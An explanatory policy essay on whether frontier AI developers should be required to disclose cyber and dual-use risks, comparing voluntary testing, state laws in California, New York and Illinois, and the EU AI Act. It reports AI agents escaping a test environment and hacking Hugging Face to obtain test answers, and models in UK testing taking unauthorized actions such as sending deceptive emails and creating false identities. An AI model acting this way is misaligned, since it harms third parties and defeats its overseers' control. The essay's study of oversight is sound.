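# Should leading AI developers be required to account for the cyber and dual-use risks of their models?

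## What it means for a developer to account for a model

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can find and exploit software flaws and may help people seeking biological or chemical weapons, but the same abilities also help defenders and scientists. A developer accounts for a model by giving outsiders information about it or letting them examine it, so that they do not have to take the developer's word. In the United States, this has depended largely on voluntary agreement at the federal level since January 2025, although California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require parts of it. Legislators, developers and security researchers disagree about whether the law should require more and who should receive the required information or access.

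### Dual use

A dual-use capability is an ability of a model that serves both protective and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, and the flaw was then patched. An attacker with the same model would also have read the code, spotted the error, and confirmed that it causes a crash. Whether the finding leads to protection or harm depends on what the finder does with it and how quickly a fix reaches the machines that need it.

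Biology has a similar problem. If a model could predict how a change in a virus's genetic sequence alters its behaviour, a laboratory could use it to design a vaccine that still works as the virus mutates, but someone else could use it to choose a mutation that makes the virus more dangerous. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Secretary of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how AI can increase biosecurity risks and how AI applied to biology can reduce them. A pathogen can't be patched the way maintainers patch OpenBSD. The order also provided for better safeguards in the synthetic DNA and RNA industry, which turns digital designs into physical material.

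### Kinds of account and who receives them

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, in which a developer states which severe risks it looks for, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it will add once a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires certain developers to publish a framework on their websites, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Under Illinois's SB 315, the framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using a model inside the company, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

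Unlike a framework, which describes how a company intends to behave, test results describe a particular model. They come from capability evaluations, which are structured tests such as a simulated attack on a network, and from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses. A detailed record of what a model can do for an attacker is useful to attackers, which is a reason to give different recipients different versions. SB 53 takes roughly this approach by having the developer post a report on its website before it makes a new frontier model available to others, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services.

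Incident reports notify an authority that a model caused, or nearly caused, a defined harm. In Illinois, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). There is no settled definition of an incident. A federal bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas would give developers seven days to notify the Secretary of Commerce (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Its definition covers the theft of a model, attempts by a model to resist shutdown, and the discovery that a model could support attacks on critical infrastructure, so a test result showing that capability would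 count as an incident even if nothing had gone wrong.

In all of these, the developer writes its own account. An audit lets someone else check it. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act requires annual audits by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. The auditor examines the developer's compliance rather than the model's safety, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

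Access differs from disclosure because outsiders use or inspect the model itself, perhaps in a version without safeguards. The main American testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A year later, it still lacked formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The UK's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and both test models by agreement with their developers. These agreements can be narrow. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier American ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left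 out other frontier companies.

Requiring approval before release is the heaviest duty, because it lets a government block or delay a model's release as well as test the model. In May 2026, some White House officials favoured a right to test models without a right to hold them back, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

| Kind of account | Who may receive it | Example, as of December 2026 |
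|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, and through publication everyone else | California and Illinois laws |
| Test results | The public in a report; a government or an auditor in fuller form; an independent researcher if the developer agrees | California: website report, plus risk assessments for the state emergency office |
| Incident report | A government; the public if someone publishes it | Illinois: emergency agency and Attorney General |
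| Audit | An auditor sees the evidence; a government or the public may see findings | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Access to the model | Government testers, an auditor or an independent researcher | Voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department |
| Approval before release | A government, or a body it approves, makes the decision | Proposed in Congress |

Independent security researchers, who look for flaws but are not hired or chosen by the developer, fare worst under this arrangement. They can read whatever a company publishes, but none of the state duties above requires a developer to let them test anything.

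### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

The federal government has tried compulsory reporting once. Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that trains on broad data, generally learns without human labelling (self-supervision), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify so as to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such performance:

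- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws across many targets;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model with safeguards still met the definition, so a developer could not argue that a dangerous ability didn't count because the product blocked its use. This fits the way developers work, since filters can fail and someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) may be able to remove its safeguards.

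The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any relevant red-team tests they had conducted. The order directs the Secretary of Commerce to "require" this reporting, although Axios later wrote that it had "asked" developers to perform safety evaluations and to report.

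Nobody can know what a model will do before training it, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger. The duty applied to any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, so a comparatively small biology model could be covered. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

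The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports regular in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer each request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Biological models would have had a separate survey.

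The bureau's own estimate of the burden was modest. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well resourced, and 5,000 hours of work a year across all new respondents. It also acknowledged that the threshold was then higher than all or virtually all models in use. Only the government would have received the answers, and the bureau would have kept them all confidential, so the public and independent researchers would have learned nothing. The scheme did not include an audit or a power to stop a release.

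President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). This removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. At a Paris summit some weeks later, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that success in AI would come from building. The state laws, which came later, revived parts of the order and added a publication requirement.

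### Why the question returned in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The company judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

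The decision mattered to the legal question partly because the developer itself was now saying that broad release of its model would be dangerous, so the risk no longer looked like a forecast by outsiders. It also mattered because the developer alone had decided who would get the model and on what terms. Anthropic said that it had been in discussions with US officials, but another company might have released a similar model to everyone. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described this concern that other models would soon match Mythos and that their developers might be less cautious. Axios reported the same week that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched it.

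After a year of removing AI rules, the Trump administration became more open to them within a month. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies could release new models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was far milder and made early government access to new models voluntary.

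Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The concern was apparently a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified export-control law as the most likely legal basis, and argued that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department might have no tool except private, one-off directives of this kind. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. The episode complicates the contrast between voluntary and compulsory schemes,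 because the government could still order a developer outside a formal review process to restrict its model, with no public standard for the developer to meet.

Then in July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Mythos had raised concerns about what customers or thieves might do with a model. This time a developer's own systems caused the harm, so a duty that began only at release would have come too late. Incident reports and checks on internal use therefore became more important. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several of the bills then before Congress or in preparation. By 9 September, OpenAI itself was lobbying for mandatory national requirements, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through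 2026 midterms and beyond*.

None of this had produced a settled federal law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision after the November elections.

The dispute has four main positions. The first is voluntary cooperation, the approach of the June order, in which developers and agencies arrange access and share information by agreement, and new models need no licence or permit. The second is mandatory disclosure, in which the law requires developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent verification. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act combines these duties. The third is compulsory government testing of powerful models before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer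 and others support this, and he argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. The fourth is that independent security researchers should be able to examine models without being chosen by the developer, under a safe harbor, a promise or law that shields good-faith research from penalties.

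## The case for voluntary cooperation

A developer learns what its new model can do weeks or months before the businesses and local governments that may have to defend themselves against it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a way to use that time without a new law. Dean Ball is a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas.

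Under their plan, a developer would give a new model to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI's tests showed a threat to critical infrastructure, public bodies or private companies, CAISI would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the legal condition for using a federal cyber response fund. That fund could pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and searches for intruders. The government could not stop the release, but would spend the weeks before it preparing defenders.

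Ball and Frazier gave two reasons why companies would agree to federal testing. First, a developer that skipped testing and then saw its model used in a wave of attacks would face a public backlash. Second, companies would prefer a short, defined test to a compulsory regime, and cooperating is the most likely way to avoid one. The second reason depends on compulsion remaining a real possibility, so companies would have less reason to volunteer if Congress ruled it out for good.

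The White House makes a broader argument in its fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand" with industry, on the ground that private companies lead the world in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the order "gets the balance right". His praise did not mean that he opposed legislation, since OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements by September.

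Speed is the most practical advantage. Agencies can sign agreements under powers they already hold, while Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law at the start of December. But a president can also drop such an arrangement quickly. In late May, the White House called off the signing of an executive order on voluntary review about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning, worried that voluntary review would become licensing. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Frazier still supported voluntary review after the cancelled signing, but he and Rozenshtein concluded that a stable policy would have to come from Congress.

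### What the June order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computer systems and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

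The benchmark is a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The list does not include the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The benchmark also does not cover biology, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

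The framework lets a developer do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

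The 30 days in the order end with a model's release to the trusted partners. News reports often describe them as ending with public release, which may come later. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the draft that Trump postponed had a 90-day window, so companies that cooperate would give up much less time under the signed version.

Government access puts trade secrets at risk, because anyone who copies a model's weights has most of what the developer paid to create. The order therefore makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, permitted use and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access will leak or steal the model). Developers have good reason to want these protections, but a statute could contain them too, and the compulsory rule proposed under order 14110 included a promise of confidentiality. A statute could protect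 developers better, because the June order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a government laboratory would need a contract or some other law to sue on.

Under the final part of section 3, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. This partly answers Sacks's worry, but the clause limits only how officials may read that section and leaves other legal powers alone. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the clause does not mention export controls and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. Developers therefore have a reason not to ask for a designation, since doing so could help the government identify a model for compulsory restrictions.

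### What the August framework added

A White House official said the agencies had met their deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. They barred attendees from scanning or photographing the document, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September, so public knowledge of the framework depends on what unnamed attendees remember.

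Those sources described several additions to the order in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. They said that a covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, but Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering including them. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they prefer a version close to public release to an early one. A nearly finished model is closer to what customers will get, but reviewing it leaves the developer less time to make changes.

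During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. If she is right, the framework goes further than a test before release, because it also restricts use inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

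Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Critics with very different views objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the scheme "de facto licensing". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the companies in the room. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

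There is good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, since its contents could help attackers and would let developers train a model to perform well on the tests. Neither concern applies to the procedure for submitting a model or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Ball and Frazier had imagined a more open scheme, with CAISI relying on "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper recommends published criteria for trusted partners and assessment by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. The government could adopt both changes and keep the scheme voluntary, so these objections apply more to the August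 framework than to voluntary cooperation.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements came before the order. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That brought the total to five developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part.

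Developers frequently give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model with its safeguards in place may refuse to write an attack, and the tester then learns only that the refusal worked. To learn what a thief could do with the weights, testers need a version that doesn't refuse.

The UK's AISI gets similar access by agreement. According to Ball and Frazier, it found that Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails and creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI disclosed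 this itself, so access by agreement can produce findings that embarrass both the developers and the tester.

Supporters argue that this kind of candour depends on trust. A company that volunteers a model without safeguards can explain its weaknesses to the testers, whereas a company under a legal duty may have its lawyers work out the least it can hand over. Ball and Frazier add the condition that CISA must treat what it learns as carefully as it treats reports of software flaws from private researchers, or developers will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

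The agreements show that developers will sometimes give deep access voluntarily. But it's unclear whether a legal duty would produce less access, because no government has run both systems side by side with the same companies. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave developers free to offer more. If access is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can decline, delay or narrow the test.

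Scarce expertise is another argument for working together. A useful test may need both developers, who know their models best, and government specialists, who know about classified threats. A compulsory system would also need many qualified government testers, but CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. In April 2026, the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

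Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves doubted whether CAISI could keep up, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. But a shortage of testers weakens voluntary review just as it would weaken compulsory review, and it results partly from how much the government chooses to spend. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The shortage is a better argument against a law that makes every release wait for a government test than against one that requires companies to publish or report.

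### The September accord and embedded evaluators

After the summer's breaches, developers promised more outside scrutiny. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, people from outside organizations who work inside a developer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could in principle watch a model during training and internal use, which reviewers who see only a nearly finished model can't do. But as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations altogether.

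On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The signatories are not the same as the five developers that test with CAISI. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, and Meta signed but was not among the five in May.

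The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
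| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a longer passage of the same statement, in which the controls also cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. This would make the accord broader than the June order, whose benchmark covers only cyber abilities.

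The voluntary approach should produce audits sooner. The accord's auditors should be at work a year before Illinois requires its first independent audits in 2028. The value of the accord's audits is less certain. Each company hires its own auditor, the phrase "internal standards" suggests that each also writes its own rules, and the companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board review. The administration had not said by November how it would monitor any of this. None of the dates had passed in early December, so the companies had not yet kept or broken these promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House has also considered giving the accord legal force. That would turn it into the sort of scheme Sacks had warned about.

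### Competition with China

Trump said he postponed the May draft because the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to get in the way of its lead. Waiting for a review does delay a model's release. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged this even when the review window was 90 days, but thought the threat serious enough to justify the wait. They also warned that if a serious attack came and the government had no orderly process, it would write rules in a panic, and those could slow American companies far more.

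Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that cooperates loses time to an American rival that doesn't, whereas a law would make both wait equally long. Neither arrangement makes a Chinese developer wait. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." The framework also exempts open models, so it would exclude many of the best Chinese ones even if their developers wanted to take part. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought this exemption might boost Chinese companies.

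The argument from competition is therefore strongest against a requirement to hold a model back for testing. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents or to let an auditor examine records, because these take up staff time but neither has to delay a release.

### Whether the president could compel cooperation

Ball and Frazier also argued that the president probably had no power to impose a testing requirement. They looked most closely at the Defense Production Act, the basis for the reporting duty in order 14110. Title I lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts. Title III provides loans and grants to increase the production of critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information, for instance by inspecting a company's books and property to find weak points in a supply chain. They concluded that none of these covers an order to hand over an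 AI model for testing. They briefly dismissed two other statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, saying that courts would probably reject such stretched readings.

Their reasoning is more persuasive when applied to access to models than to disclosure of information. Title VII covers business records in their own right, and demanding existing test results is close to demanding those records. Demanding the model itself goes well beyond that. Biden's order mostly called for information rather than access.

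Five weeks after their article appeared, the government showed with its June directive to Anthropic that it could compel a developer in another way. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes the directive as a private "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Anthropic worked with the government on security before the models returned, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The president therefore seems to have little power to require a test in advance but strong power to restrict a model afterwards. Companies that know this may not feel entirely free to refuse a request for early access.

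Doubts about the president's authority don't count against legislation. Ball and Frazier's warning that a mandatory regime "would likely run afoul of the law" was about one that the executive branch created from existing statutes. Congress could pass a statute specifying which companies must provide a model or a report, which agency receives it, how that agency must protect it, and what a court may review.

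## The case for mandatory disclosure, incident reports and audits

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Supporters of mandatory disclosure don't want such information to depend on a company's choice. They want the law to require disclosure and outside checks, but still let developers release models without prior approval.

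Supporters of these requirements start from the gap between what developers know and what others can see. A developer has the test results, the activity logs and the record of every safeguard that failed, while officials and customers usually see only the finished product. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that compulsory incident reports narrow this gap by revealing events that companies might prefer to keep quiet. Companies often have a reason to stay silent, because publishing a failure can drive away customers and invite lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as a rival with the same weakness in its own test environment.

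Competition further discourages candour. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than companies that don't. A law that binds all of them would reduce the advantage of staying quiet. California's legislature gave a related reason for SB 53. It found that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish safety frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

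However, a developer can report only what it has found. Arnold and Llerena warn against requiring developers to report the results of risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for those assessments, since a company could then avoid reporting bad results by testing less.

### California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

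Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may publish all this "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the law doesn't require a waiting period.

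The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
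- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks covers a model that attacks on its own, but appears to leave out a hacker who uses a model to find flaws and directs the attack himself. Such use was a large part of the concern about Mythos.

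A large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses third parties, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the state requires it to follow its own framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, notes that this makes the developer's commitments legally binding. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

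The law gives the state another source of information by protecting employees who report violations of it or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't.

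SB 53 does not require audits, but on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to build up the profession that could perform them. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free from the control of the companies they assess. The act explicitly does not require developers to engage these organizations or undergo audits. It does offer a mild incentive, because an audit performed to a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It does not require developers to hire an auditor either.

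### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions and thresholds from California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act exempts universities and requires developers to register. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

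New York shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but accounts differ on when the clock starts. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a "reasonable belief" standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, describes 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident occurred. A company that takes two weeks to reach a determination would have much longer to report under Wiley's reading.

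Illinois's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that passed the first chamber, sets out how the audit would work. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result.

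The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the method and the evidence. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Under this version of the bill, even the state's emergency agency and Attorney General receive a redacted copy, so the auditor might be the only outsider to see the full evidence.

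### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

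A code of practice finished in July 2025 gives providers one way to show that they comply with the law. Signatories agree to test their own models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched in earnest and found no qualified evaluator. Providers that choose not to sign must show compliance by other means.

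The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a provider. It can also go beyond disclosure and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but providers don't need its approval to release one.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Recipients | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
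|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those training models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
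| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California, for models developed or operated at least partly in New York | Largely as in California, plus registration | Public; Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California, plus registration and an annual independent audit | Public; emergency agency; Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
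| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Fines can be much larger in Europe than in the United States. A company with revenue just above $500 million risks a fine of about $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, for a violation in California, but could be fined €15 million in Europe. The gap grows with revenue because the American limits are fixed.

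### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Whether OpenAI had to report this in California depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident" in SB 53. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
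- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody suffered a physical injury, so the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control did not apply. The breach resembles the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer could therefore lose control of a model that then attacks another company, and owe no report under those provisions because the harm happened to be limited.

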